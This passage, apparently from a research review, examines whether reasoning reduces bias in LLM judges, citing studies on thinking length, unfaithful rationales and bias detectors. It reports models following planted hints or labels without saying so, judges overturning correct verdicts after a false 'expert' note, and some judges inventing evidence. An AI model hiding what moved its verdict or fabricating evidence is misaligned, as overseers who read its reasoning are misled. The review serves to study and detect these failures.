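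For the strong judges in Tu and colleagues' study, the same formulas give a different result from accuracy alone. On Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions, Claude's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0% when it saw the reasoning, but its d′ fell from 1.88 to 1.59. Claude had become stricter, which raises accuracy when three-quarters of the answers are wrong. d′ fell for all ten judges on this set. GLM4-Z1's dropped from 1.54 to 0.87, while GLM4-32B's dropped only from 1.53 to 1.41. Only 116 of the answers were right, so the smaller changes could be noise, but there is no sign here that reading the reasoning helped any judge tell right answers from wrong ones.

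### When reasoning is good evidence

It isn't always a mistake to give an answer more credit because of its reasoning. How much more depends on how often right and wrong answers come with reasoning that looks this good:

odds(right | reasoning) = odds(right) × P(reasoning | right) / P(reasoning | wrong)

Suppose 23% of a model's answers are right, as with Qwen3-8B on Natural Questions. If the reasoning is convincing for 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, convincing reasoning should raise a judge's confidence in an answer only from 23% to about 25%. Now suppose the judge can check each step, and every step passes for 90% of right answers but only 10% of wrong ones. Reasoning that passes should then raise the judge's confidence from 23% to about 73%.

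The same text can be strong evidence for one judge and almost worthless to another. A worked calculation is useful to a judge that can redo the arithmetic. A fluent recollection of a music video is of little use to a judge that knows nothing about the video. Phrases like "let me think" are not evidence for any judge, since anyone can put them before any answer.

The problem is worse when a better model writes the answers, because its wrong answers also come with convincing reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 got 46% of the questions right, twice Qwen3-8B's share, which justifies trusting it somewhat more but not accepting 63% of its wrong answers, let alone 87%.

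Flawed reasoning is also weaker evidence of a wrong answer than it seems. Tu and colleagues point out that developers usually train reasoning models on whether the final answer is right, so a correct answer can follow a flawed trace. Such traces may be why Claude rejected 44% of the correct answers after reading Qwen3-8B's reasoning. Or the traces may have shown that Qwen3-8B was guessing. One trace switches back and forth between 1957 and 1958 as the year Toyota came to the United States, and a judge told to say "certain" only when it is sure might reasonably not say it.

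*Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports that single judges, even frontier models, do poorly at finding defects in long reasoning traces. A group of open-weight models that discussed their verdicts did significantly better, at 8 to 16% of the cost of a frontier judge.

Another approach is to make the judge commit to its evidence before it states a preference. Tapwal and colleagues found that confident wording could shift verdicts even between identical summaries. In their method, the judge writes notes on each summary, with quotations from the source document. It can't edit these notes and must base its scores on them alone. They report that this made verdicts and explanations much less sensitive to irrelevant cues. But the judge still reads the confident wording while taking notes, so it could choose quotations that support the summary it already prefers.

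## Does longer thinking reduce bias?

There is no good evidence that longer thinking reliably reduces bias. In the most direct experiment, bias stayed about the same as models thought for longer, but the amount of thinking varied much less than planned. Some comparisons of long and short reasoning traces link longer traces to less bias and others to more, and such comparisons can be badly misleading. Most of this research concerns estimates, exam questions or decisions about people. The few studies that vary how much a judge thinks mostly measure its agreement or consistency rather than its bias.

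### The dose-response prediction

If reasoning corrects bias, more reasoning should correct more of it. Testing this means giving the same model the same questions and varying only how long it thinks. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends spending more tokens on reasoning as a general remedy for position bias, based on evidence that how well reasoning models answered questions about a set of documents depended less on where the relevant document was. But those models differ from the others in more than the number of tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer thinking.

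In the earlier model of how cues change verdicts, a judge prefers the right answer by m in log-odds, and a cue pulls it the other way by b. Suppose longer thinking multiplies or divides one of these by k, a number above 1. There are at least three possibilities:

| What longer thinking does | Preference with the cue | Verdicts the cue changes |
|---|---|---|
| Weakens the cue | m − b/k | Fewer |
| Strengthens the case for the right answer | km − b | Fewer |
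| Hardens whatever lean is there | k(m − b) | The same number |

If m is 1 and b is 1.5, the cue changes the verdict, and the judge gives the right answer a probability of 38%. If k is 2, either of the first two effects restores the right verdict. Hardening leaves the verdict wrong and lowers the probability of the right answer to 27%, so the judge is more confident in its mistake.

### Requested and actual thinking

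Obada Kraishan tested the prediction in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, the study that found reasoning models no less biased than their non-reasoning counterparts . It concerns managerial decisions, not judging. Each of the 30 short scenarios has a neutral version and a version with a biasing feature, such as an irrelevant number that might act as an anchor. Seven models chose from numbered options, ten times per version, for 12,350 calls in all. The bias score is the shift in the average choice divided by the length of the scale:

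s = k · (mean choice with the feature − mean choice without it) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of options, and k is +1 or −1, set so that a positive score means the model moved in the direction people usually do. The size of the bias is |s|, which ignores direction.

Kraishan asked the reasoning models to use at most 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 thinking tokens, and also asked for none. The models often did something else. This is how many tokens they used on average:

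| Thinking requested | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| Up to 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| Up to 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| Up to 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

The service that relayed the requests converted GPT-5.1's three token limits into a single effort level, and nothing enforced the limits for R1 and Qwen3. Kraishan therefore used actual token counts to measure the amount of thinking. No model's bias fell reliably as its token count rose. GPT-5.1's bias rose slightly (by 0.008 per doubling of tokens, p = 0.018), but that is effectively a comparison of thinking with no thinking.

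Kraishan treats Claude as the only model whose amount of thinking was properly controlled. But the analysis used the logarithm of the token count, and on that scale nearly all of Claude's range is the step from no thinking to some. The three nonzero ceilings span a factor of only about 1.4. For R1 and Qwen3, the paper's two statistical methods give trends in opposite directions. So the study is decent evidence that switching thinking on did not reduce these biases, but weak evidence about what happens when a model thinks for much longer.

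The score, |s|, may also count sensible choices as bias. Anchoring was the only bias that ran in the same direction as in humans. On loss aversion, all seven models moved the opposite way, by 0.586 on average. Kraishan points out that someone maximising expected value would do the same. If the models were doing this, the problem affects five of the 30 scenarios, and better reasoning could make the score worse.

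A simple instruction may have worked better than extra thinking. When the prompt told models to restate every number in it before answering, anchoring fell in all five anchoring scenarios (p = 0.057). With only five scenarios, a simple sign test can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold even if anchoring falls in all of them, because its lowest possible p-value is 0.0625. The effect was small. The instruction lowered anchoring by 0.015, about a seventh of a step on an 11-point scale, compared with a study-wide average of 0.163.

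### Why long traces can look less biased

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, report what looks like the opposite result. They asked models for estimates that are hard to check, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt mentioned a bet: if the estimate came out above a threshold, the user would donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. A second version swapped the two causes. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so an unbiased model should land on the good side half the time:

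bias = 2 × (share of estimates on the good side − 0.5)

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, and GPT-5.6 scored 0.16. The researchers also sorted each model's answers into five groups by reasoning length. In most models, answers with longer reasoning were less biased. The exceptions were the Qwen models and Gemini 2.5.

Betley and colleagues nevertheless reject the conclusion that longer thinking prevents bias, because models tended to think for longer when their first estimate was on the bad side of the threshold. An invented example shows how much this can distort the comparison. Suppose a model makes 100 estimates and stops in the 50 cases where its first attempt lands on the good side. It keeps revising the other 50, and 30 of them end up on the good side.

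| Traces | On the good side | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 50 of 50 | 1.0 |
| Long | 30 of 50 | 0.2 |
| All | 80 of 100 | 0.6 |
| All, if the model had kept its first estimate | 50 of 100 | 0 |

The long traces look much less biased than the short ones, yet the extra thinking created all of the bias.

Some real traces resemble this. In one, the good cause would win if Claude Opus 4.6 estimated fewer than 40 million giraffe spots. Its estimates went from 54 million to 52.6 million, 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million. Across all the questions, Claude Opus 4.7's estimates also drifted towards the side that favoured the good cause as its reasoning went on.

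But the paper contains better evidence in favour of longer thinking. Claude models were less biased at higher reasoning levels, and the researchers set the level before the model made any estimate, so an unwelcome first estimate can't explain the difference. A higher level may change how a model reasons as well as how long, but comparing reasoning levels is closer to an experiment on thinking length than comparing trace lengths is.

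### Length and overthinking

Researchers use "overthinking" to mean different things. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), it means thinking past the point where accuracy starts to fall. When the researchers lengthened reasoning with prompts such as "Wait" and "Think more", accuracy rose at first, then declined. With the same total budget, several separate reasoning traces worked better than one long one. Because the researchers imposed the extra length, this is stronger evidence about its effects than a correlation would be, but it concerns accuracy, not bias.

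*BIASTRACE* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) uses the word to mean repeated second-guessing in the trace, or returning to the same options more than three times. The paper studies social stereotypes with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. Some questions don't contain enough information to answer, and for these the right choice is "unknown". An answer counted as biased if it was wrong and matched the stereotype. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B gave such answers only 0.72% of the time.

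Another language model labelled the traces, and its overthinking labels agreed reasonably well with those of human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.64). Overthinking was the strongest predictor of a biased answer among the labelled behaviours. Traces labelled as overthinking were also much longer, averaging 885 tokens compared with 378 for the others.

Ramineni and colleagues put overthinking and trace length into one statistical model to separate their effects. Overthinking multiplied the odds of a biased answer by 2.47, which would raise a risk of 0.72% to about 1.8%. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm of length multiplied the odds by 4.09. If these are natural logarithms, going from 378 to 885 tokens multiplies the odds by about 3.3. So overthinking predicts bias even among traces of equal length, as Ramineni and colleagues emphasise, but length predicts it at least as well.

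Neither figure shows that thinking longer caused the biased answers. A confusing question could make a model both think longer and give a stereotyped answer. When the researchers directly increased the amount of thinking, by raising GPT-OSS-120B from low to medium effort, biased answers became less common, the opposite of what the correlation in the Qwen models would suggest. However, the model did very little thinking at either setting, averaging 24 tokens at low effort and 86 at medium. At least half the low-effort answers had no reasoning trace, and even at medium effort the model showed no overthinking.

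The same paper also tested a different way to use more compute for thinking, in which small models answered each of 1,100 BBQ questions eight times and took the majority answer. In the last column, a judge first discarded the traces it flagged as likely to lead to a biased answer.

| Model | Biased answers: one trace | Majority of eight | Majority after discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.6% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
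| Qwen3-4B | 4.3% | 4.0% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.8% | 16.5% | 11.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.4% | 12.4% | 7.4% |

Eight times as much reasoning barely reduced bias in three of the four models. This makes sense, because voting cancels out random mistakes but keeps the ones a model makes most of the time. Discarding suspect traces reduced bias more, but DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model, decided which traces were suspect, so some of the improvement probably came from its better judgment.

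### First impressions

Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The First Impression Problem* that some traces run long because the model forms a guess as soon as it reads a question, then keeps re-examining its work when its reasoning contradicts that guess. When asked how many times "r" appears in "strawberry", DeepSeek-R1 counted three, but its first guess was two, so it kept rechecking.

The researchers measured each model's first impression by making it answer immediately, without reasoning, 64 times per question. They tested three reasoning models on counting letters, logic puzzles and competition maths, none of which is a judging task. When the immediate answers were far from the eventual one, reasoning traces were 21% to 43% longer. Question difficulty doesn't seem to be the reason, because the models took about as long to reach their first reasoned answer in either case, and the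 extra length came after it.

Dang and colleagues then tested two interventions on a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. In one experiment, they deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model had reached an answer. This cut the remaining reasoning by 31% to 53%, with little loss of accuracy on the simple tasks and some gains on the harder ones. On one set of 30 maths problems, the model's correct answers rose from 11 to 14.

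In the other, they trained the model on statements giving either the right or the wrong letter count for a particular word, then asked it about that word. The comparison models had learned similar statements about other words.

| First impression | Average length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong count taught | 455 tokens | 83.4% |
| Comparison | 356 tokens | 89.5% |
| Right count taught | 412 tokens | 76.6% |
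| Comparison | 601 tokens | 67.0% |

(The two comparisons differ because the researchers taught wrong counts for words the model had found easy and right counts for words it had found hard.)

A wrong first impression made the model think for longer and lowered its accuracy by 6 points. Someone who compared only trace lengths might therefore blame the extra length for mistakes that the wrong impression caused. Shortening the traces doesn't solve the problem either. One training method cut them by more than half, but they were still 27% longer when the first impression was far off, compared with 32% before the training.

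Something similar may happen to judges. In the study of tampered machine learning experiments, several models wrote longer traces when they read the flawed design first, even when they chose correctly. Perhaps they needed extra reasoning to overcome their first impression. Dang and colleagues also found that the model's attention to the question rose more than fourfold just before it started to reconsider. A judge's prompt contains the answers along with their length, formatting and order, so each reconsideration could expose it to the same cues again. None of the studies here tested this directly.

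### Thinking that hardens a lean

Another proposed mechanism is that thinking strengthens whichever lean a model already has, fair or not. This resembles the sharpening that happens when ordinary judges explain their scores. Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect in *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* They had three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models predict, with thinking on and off, whether someone earns over $50,000, will reoffend or will default on a credit card. Each person appeared twice, with only their sex or race changed.

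| | Same answer for both versions, thinking on | Different answers, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer, thinking off | 37,208 | 3,508 |
| Different answers, thinking off | 620 | 68 |

Thinking created 3,508 disagreements and resolved 620, raising the share of pairs with different answers from 1.7% to 8.6%. In the new disagreements, the average gap between the two versions' probabilities of "yes" rose from 0.024 to 0.835, so the models gave their conflicting answers with high confidence.

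The ratio of nearly six to one makes the effect of thinking look worse than it is. Thinking resolved 90% of the disagreements, but there were only 688 to resolve. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the imbalance is largely due to how few pairs started in disagreement.

The new disagreements are also probably not all bias in the sense of a systematic shift. On income, the models answered yes only for the man in 754 of the new disagreements and only for the woman in 697, a difference small enough to be chance. Changing "he" to "she" may have altered the reasoning just as any small edit might. Pan and colleagues rule out sampling noise because the models always chose their most likely next word, but the models could still be sensitive to wording. Changing an equally irrelevant detail would have been a useful control. QwQ-32B's new disagreements about reoffending do look like real bias, since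 it predicted reoffending only for the non-white version in 269 cases and only for the white version in 82.

To see how the disagreements developed, the researchers cut each trace at ten points and made the model answer at each one. In pairs that ended in disagreement, one version usually kept its original answer while the other gradually moved to the opposite one, and the gap grew as the reasoning continued. Some growth was inevitable because the researchers had grouped the pairs by their final answers.

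Hardening can't be the whole explanation. If a model leans towards "yes" for both versions of a person, strengthening both leans produces two confident yeses. One answer has to switch to "no" before hardening can produce a confident disagreement. Hardening also doesn't fully explain the portfolio choices in Buchanan and Foster's study. With chain of thought, three small models leaned more strongly towards the first portfolio, as expected from hardening, but Qwen 3 8B switched from a slight preference for the first (0.305) to a strong preference for the second (−1.141).

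These results also conflict with one of the few matched tests of an actual judge. In Jayarao and colleagues' study, thinking roughly halved how often a sentence about demographics changed Qwen 3 4B's verdicts. Thinking may help a judge more because a judge can often find an error that settles the verdict. A forecaster with only a few facts about someone's job and education may find nothing decisive, so more thinking may just let its prediction drift.

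### Varying a judge's own budget

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) varied the reasoning effort of two LLM judges grading maths proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 2,400 reasoning tokens at its default setting and 10,400 at its high setting, which raised the cost of 200 gradings from about $7 to $29. Its agreement on which proofs should pass was 84.0% at both settings. Ten verdicts changed, but as many became wrong as became right. GPT-OSS-120B did improve, from 72% agreement at minimal effort to 84% at the highest.

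More thinking evidently helps some judges reach better verdicts but doesn't help others. The study doesn't show whether it also makes them less biased, because it measured agreement and added no biasing cues. If GPT-OSS-120B became more confident in the right verdicts, cues should change fewer of them, but the agreement figures don't measure that.

*SLMJury* (2026) tests small judges with token limits ranging from 10, for a one-word verdict, to 8,192, in thinking mode. The settings also differ in their prompts and in how randomly the judge picks its words, so any difference in results could have causes other than length.

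*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judges without the explanation they normally wrote before their verdicts. One of its measures was consistency, meaning whether a judge's separate scores for two answers matched its choice when it compared them directly. Without the explanation, most judges became less consistent on easy pairs. On hard pairs, weaker judges often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest stayed the same or improved slightly.

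In some settings, LLM judges may have little length bias for longer thinking to reduce. Every judge in *Reliability without Validity* scored below 0.011 for length bias, including seven reasoning models with their reasoning turned off. The researchers warn that this result depends on their prompt and how they measured length bias, and that turning reasoning back on could raise or lower the scores.

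## Does a judge's written reasoning show what moved its verdict?

A judge's written reasoning often leaves out what moved its verdict. When researchers attached irrelevant labels to answers, judges changed many of their choices but seldom mentioned the labels. Models that reason before answering mention misleading hints more often, at least in their thinking traces, but the rate varies enormously between models. The reasoning of some recent judges does show their bias, because they write down the right conclusion and then defer to a note containing false information.

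### What makes a rationale faithful?

A rationale is faithful if it names the factors that changed the verdict. Suppose a judge would pick answer A, but picks B when B is labeled as written by an expert, and then explains that B is clearer. That rationale is unfaithful even if B is clearer, because it omits the label.

Faithful reasoning would be valuable even if it didn't reduce bias. If a judge wrote that it preferred B because of the expert label, whoever runs the evaluation could remove the label and ask again, whereas an unfaithful rationale wouldn't reveal the label's influence.

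Nobody can list everything that influenced a verdict, so Tapwal and colleagues test for something narrower. Let X be the texts, C an irrelevant cue, r the verdict, and φ(e) some measurable property of the explanation e. A judge is "cue-invariant" if:

- P(r | X, C) = P(r | X)
- E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X]

The first condition fails if the cue changes the verdict, and the second fails if it changes the explanation. Together they test whether the cue has any influence, so a judge that follows a label and says so in its explanation fails both, even though the explanation is faithful.

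### *The Silent Judge*

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, tested whether judges disclose the influence of labels on their verdicts. They took 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a set of explanations written by Reddit users, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. Sentences in the prompt labelled each text by author (a human, an expert, a language model or unknown) or by date (1950 or 2025). They then swapped the labels and changed nothing else.

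On ELI5, GPT-4o picked the first answer 72% of the time when that answer had the 2025 label and 42% when it had the 1950 label, a shift of 30 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted by 16 points. On the stories, the shifts were 16 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Gemini. None of the judges' justifications mentioned a label; they cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

The 30 points are a net figure, so at least 30 of GPT-4o's 100 choices changed, and more did if some changed in the opposite direction. The judge could have cited the date as a sensible reason, since a scientific explanation from 1950 could be out of date, which makes it stranger that its written reasoning didn't mention the date.

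A large limitation of *The Silent Judge* for this question is that its prompt had models give their choice before their reason. A language model writes its output in order, so the reason couldn't have affected the choice. The study shows how models justify a verdict after the fact, but it provides no direct evidence about reasoning before scoring.

A follow-up, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, used the same verdict-first prompt with six judges and more kinds of label. These are some of the more revealing results:

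| Judge | Label | Texts | Shift, in points | Justifications that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | LitBench | 71 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Date | ELI5 | 37 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Date | LitBench | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | ELI5 | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | LitBench | 29 | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's education | LitBench | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's ethnicity | ELI5 | −3 | 46% |

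The title overstates the finding a little, because Gemma and Qwen often mentioned the date on ELI5, though they still followed it. Qwen also mentioned the author's ethnicity in almost half of its justifications while hardly shifting its verdicts, so a mention isn't good evidence of influence either.

Searching a judge's rationales for mentions of a cue can miss verdicts the cue changed and flag verdicts it didn't. Suppose a cue changes 100 of a judge's 1,000 verdicts, and the judge mentions it in 25 of those and in 180 of the other 900. The search would find only a quarter of the changed verdicts, and only 25 of the 205 verdicts it flagged (12%) would be ones the cue had changed.

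### When the reasoning comes first

A judge that reasons first can at least use its reasoning to decide. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) argues that a judge whose output format puts the reasoning before the verdict has already committed itself in the reasoning, and that the verdict merely transcribes that commitment. But a cue can act earlier, by influencing which merits and faults the judge writes down. In that case the reasoning does produce the verdict, but it doesn't mention the cue that influenced it.

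In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested answer, and found that models followed them while giving other reasons in their chains of thought. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions given to models trained to reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it followed only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful traces were longer than the faithful ones, so a trace's length is not evidence that it is faithful.

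*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. The share of cases in which a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The share also varied by type of hint, averaging 53.9% for hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with people and 35.5% for hints about its own earlier answer. These rates are rough, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall figures up to 12.9 points apart.

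Where one looks also matters. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for hint-related words in 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested:

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking trace and visible answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking trace only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B is the extreme case, with hint-related words in 93% of its thinking traces and none of its visible answers. Anyone checking a reasoning judge should read the trace as well as the verdict's short explanation. However, the search terms included ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can appear for other reasons. A judge can also mention a hint without saying that it followed it.

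*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used tasks closer to judging than exam questions with planted hints. Seven models reasoned about hiring, loans and university admissions before deciding yes or no. The researchers generated pairs of applications that differed in one feature, then looked for features that shifted decisions but that the models cited in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

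Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from a minority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the changed decisions. In one pair of applications, it treated a debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable for one applicant, but as outweighed by good credit for the other. An LLM judge could similarly call a long answer thorough when it carries a flattering label and padded when it doesn't.

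In this study, training a model to reason didn't make its explanations more transparent. On loan decisions, QwQ-32B and its non-reasoning relative Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct cited nearly the same share of the candidate features (97.0% and 97.2%) and had the same number of uncited biases. The measure is also lenient, because dismissing a feature as irrelevant counts as citing it. Grok 4.1 Fast looked the most transparent partly because it often noted demographic details, sometimes adding that they were irrelevant to the loan. If a detail it called irrelevant did affect the decision, the trace would contain a false denial but still count as disclosure.

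Position bias is even harder to find in a single rationale, since a judge is unlikely to write that it chose an answer because it came first. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports that four judges' internal activations before the verdict predicted whether swapping the answers would change the verdict. The study doesn't show that the judges used this signal, but it suggests looking for position bias beyond the written rationale.

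### Judges that defer in plain sight

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test of judges that investigate and reason before giving a verdict. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files to decide whether an AI agent had completed a task. The researchers then added a sentence claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite of the verdict the judge had given without that sentence.

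The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and dataset. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved successfully, then deferred to the expert and gave the agent a failing verdict.

Three language models compared each overturned verdict with the judge's original run. They classified 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmful changes and 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's as "over-trust", in which the judge states the right conclusion in its reasoning and then overrides it. Opus 4.7 was one of the three classifiers and broke ties, so it helped classify its own failures. Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B more often stopped investigating early or invented evidence.

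Over-trust is bad judging, but the reasoning is fairly faithful. A reader, or a program that compares the judge's findings with its verdict, could catch the contradiction. Invented evidence is harder to catch because the rationale supports the verdict, so only someone who checks the files will notice.

Deference can also help. With the note, Sonnet corrected 30% of the verdicts it had got wrong without it. When a one-line warning told it not to defer to earlier reviews, only 5% of its correct verdicts became wrong, down from 18%, but it also corrected only 12% of its wrong verdicts.

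### Good reasons and real reasons

Some researchers train judges to give better reasons, but those reasons may still not show what moved the verdict. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) broke human graders' explanations into separate points and measured how many of them a judge's reasons matched. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the right answer about equally often, but o3-mini's match with human reasons was almost 50% lower.

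In their example, a user wants adverts of up to 100 characters for a game called Tips. Both models preferred the same answer as the human expert. o3's stated reasons were that the other answer broke the limit and never named the game, while o3-mini's were the better answer's emojis and clear labels. Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", but o3-mini's rationale may have been faithful. If so, it is a useful warning that emojis decided the verdict.

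Judges often reach the right verdict while giving bad reasons, because they have only two answers to choose from. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that models rarely reach the right answer to a maths problem through invalid reasoning, but often pick the better of two answers with a flawed critique. Wang and colleagues therefore multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for how well the judge's reasons matched human ones. This raised the match from 25% to 37%, whereas training on verdicts alone had lowered it. *Judging the Justification* (2026) also rewards good reasons, but without using human explanations. It rewards rationales that are valid and support the verdict.

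Both methods could improve how judges decide, or they could teach judges to write reasons that graders like while something else still influences the verdicts. Finding out which has happened requires changing a cue and checking whether the verdict changes with it.

### A separate model that looks for bias

Another approach is to have a second model check the verdict instead of prompting the judge to reflect on its own answer. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) built a "reasoning-based bias detector" for this in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*. It works even with judges that only their developers can retrain.

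They trained it as follows:

1. They made ordinary and biased versions of questions for four biases. For length, they cut the correct maths solution down to its final number and left the wrong one long. For position, they swapped the answers, and for bandwagon, they added the usual false majority. For sentiment, they rewrote the right option in a sad or frustrated tone and the wrong ones in a cheerful tone.
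2. They ran judges on both versions and labelled a verdict biased if it was right on the ordinary version and wrong on the other.
3. A teacher model read the biased version and the verdict, explained whether the verdict looked biased and gave a yes or no. The researchers kept only explanations that ended in the correct label.
4. They fine-tuned small reasoning models, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on 1,670 of these explanations.

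In use, the detector reads the question, the answers and the judge's verdict. If it flags possible bias, the judge receives its analysis and decides again. This repeats until the detector no longer flags possible bias or the process reaches a limit.

With the 8-billion-parameter detector, the accuracy of eight judges rose by an average of 18.5 points and their consistency by 10.9. Consistency here means being right on both versions. Most of the gain came from one bias:

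| Bias | Accuracy, in points | Consistency, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +37.2 | +26.2 |
| Position | not included | +7.2 |
| Bandwagon | +9.9 | +4.1 |
| Sentiment | +8.5 | +5.9 |

Much of the gain on the length test probably comes from the detector being good at maths. When GPT-4o received only the detector's label of its verdict as biased or unbiased, its accuracy rose from 71.6% to 76.4%. With the detector's full analysis, it rose to 91.2%. The analysis compares the answers in detail, so it can correct the judge's arithmetic as well as its bias.

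The same pattern is clearer in Llama 3.1 8B. Its accuracy on the biased length questions rose from 20.2% to 92.0%, but it answered both the biased and ordinary versions correctly for only 44.0% of questions, so it was right on at most 52% of the ordinary versions. As with Wang, Lou and colleagues' worked examples, the gain is too large to come only from removing a bias.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the detector had simply learned that short answers are right. They built new sets in which the longer answer or the majority's choice was always correct. A detector trained only on yes-or-no labels failed on most of these examples, while the one trained on written reasoning still performed well. This is good evidence that learning from the reasoning helped it do more than favor short or minority answers.

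The gains were smaller on outside benchmarks. On LLMBar and JudgeBench with length or bandwagon cues, the 8B detector raised average accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, and the 14B version raised it by about 5 to 11. Larger judges such as GPT-4o were more likely to keep a biased verdict after a warning.

A second reasoner can avoid some of the judge's blind spots, mainly when it has information the judge lacks or has learned which bias to look for. But it still reads the same prompt, with the same cue. In Brown and colleagues' study, a second pass that checked failing verdicts for specific evidence, without access to the tools, reduced harmful changes only from 18% to 16%. The detector also has to infer bias from a single verdict, although its training labels came from comparing two verdicts.

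Running the judge again with the order swapped or the label removed directly tests whether that cue affects the verdict, without relying on any model's account of its reasons. But someone has to think of the cue first. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model propose possible cues, and found that the two Gemma models preferred formal writing in loan applications but mostly didn't mention it.

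## Does giving reasons improve human judgment?

Giving reasons seems to improve human judgment mainly when people have to look for reasons against what they already think. Giving reasons in favour of a choice adds little, and explaining judgments of taste can make them worse. The evidence is limited, since some of the best-known results come from one or two experiments with students, and researchers have had trouble replicating one of the main findings.

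### Jams and college courses

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams chosen to span a range of quality, as judged by trained experts. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. The other half wrote down why they chose their university major.

The students who hadn't analysed the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with a rank correlation of 0.55. For those who had, it was only 0.11. These figures appear in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks. With five jams, the usual formula for a rank correlation reduces to:

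ρ = 1 − Σd²/20

Here d is the difference between a student's rank for a jam and the experts' rank. A student who swaps the experts' first and third jams, and their fourth and fifth, scores 0.5. One who swaps only the first and fourth scores 0.1. The difference between the groups is therefore large, but each student's score is noisy because it depends on so few jams.

Wilson and Schooler think analysing reasons draws attention to the wrong criteria. A student might write about a jam's chunkiness because it is easy to describe, then give it too much weight. Students' ratings did closely match how much they said they liked the jams when giving reasons, but they may have matched the two on purpose because they expected someone to check. If Wilson and Schooler are right, this failure differs from rationalisation because the reasons changed the ratings and made them worse.

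The experiment has two problems. Most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have been describing a fading memory. In an early version, five students gave their reasons straight after each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but five is too few to conclude much. It's also not obvious that students ought to like what experts like. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) used a better standard, students' later satisfaction with their choices. Students who analysed their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less happy with it a few weeks later than students who hadn't.

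In their second study, Wilson and Schooler asked 243 students to choose college courses. One group analysed their reasons, another evaluated every attribute of every course, and a control group did neither. Both kinds of introspection led to choices that matched expert opinion less well than the control group's. The explanation for the second group is that rating many attributes makes people's judgments less extreme, so the alternatives start to look alike.

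Tordesillas and Chaiken (1999), in *Thinking too much or too little?*, ran a modified version of the course study. Students who reflected on their decisions processed the course descriptions less and were generally worse at separating important information from unimportant. They also said they hadn't weighted the information as they should have, so they probably hadn't deliberately switched to a better strategy. On this account, introspection harms judgment partly by drawing attention away from the thing being judged.

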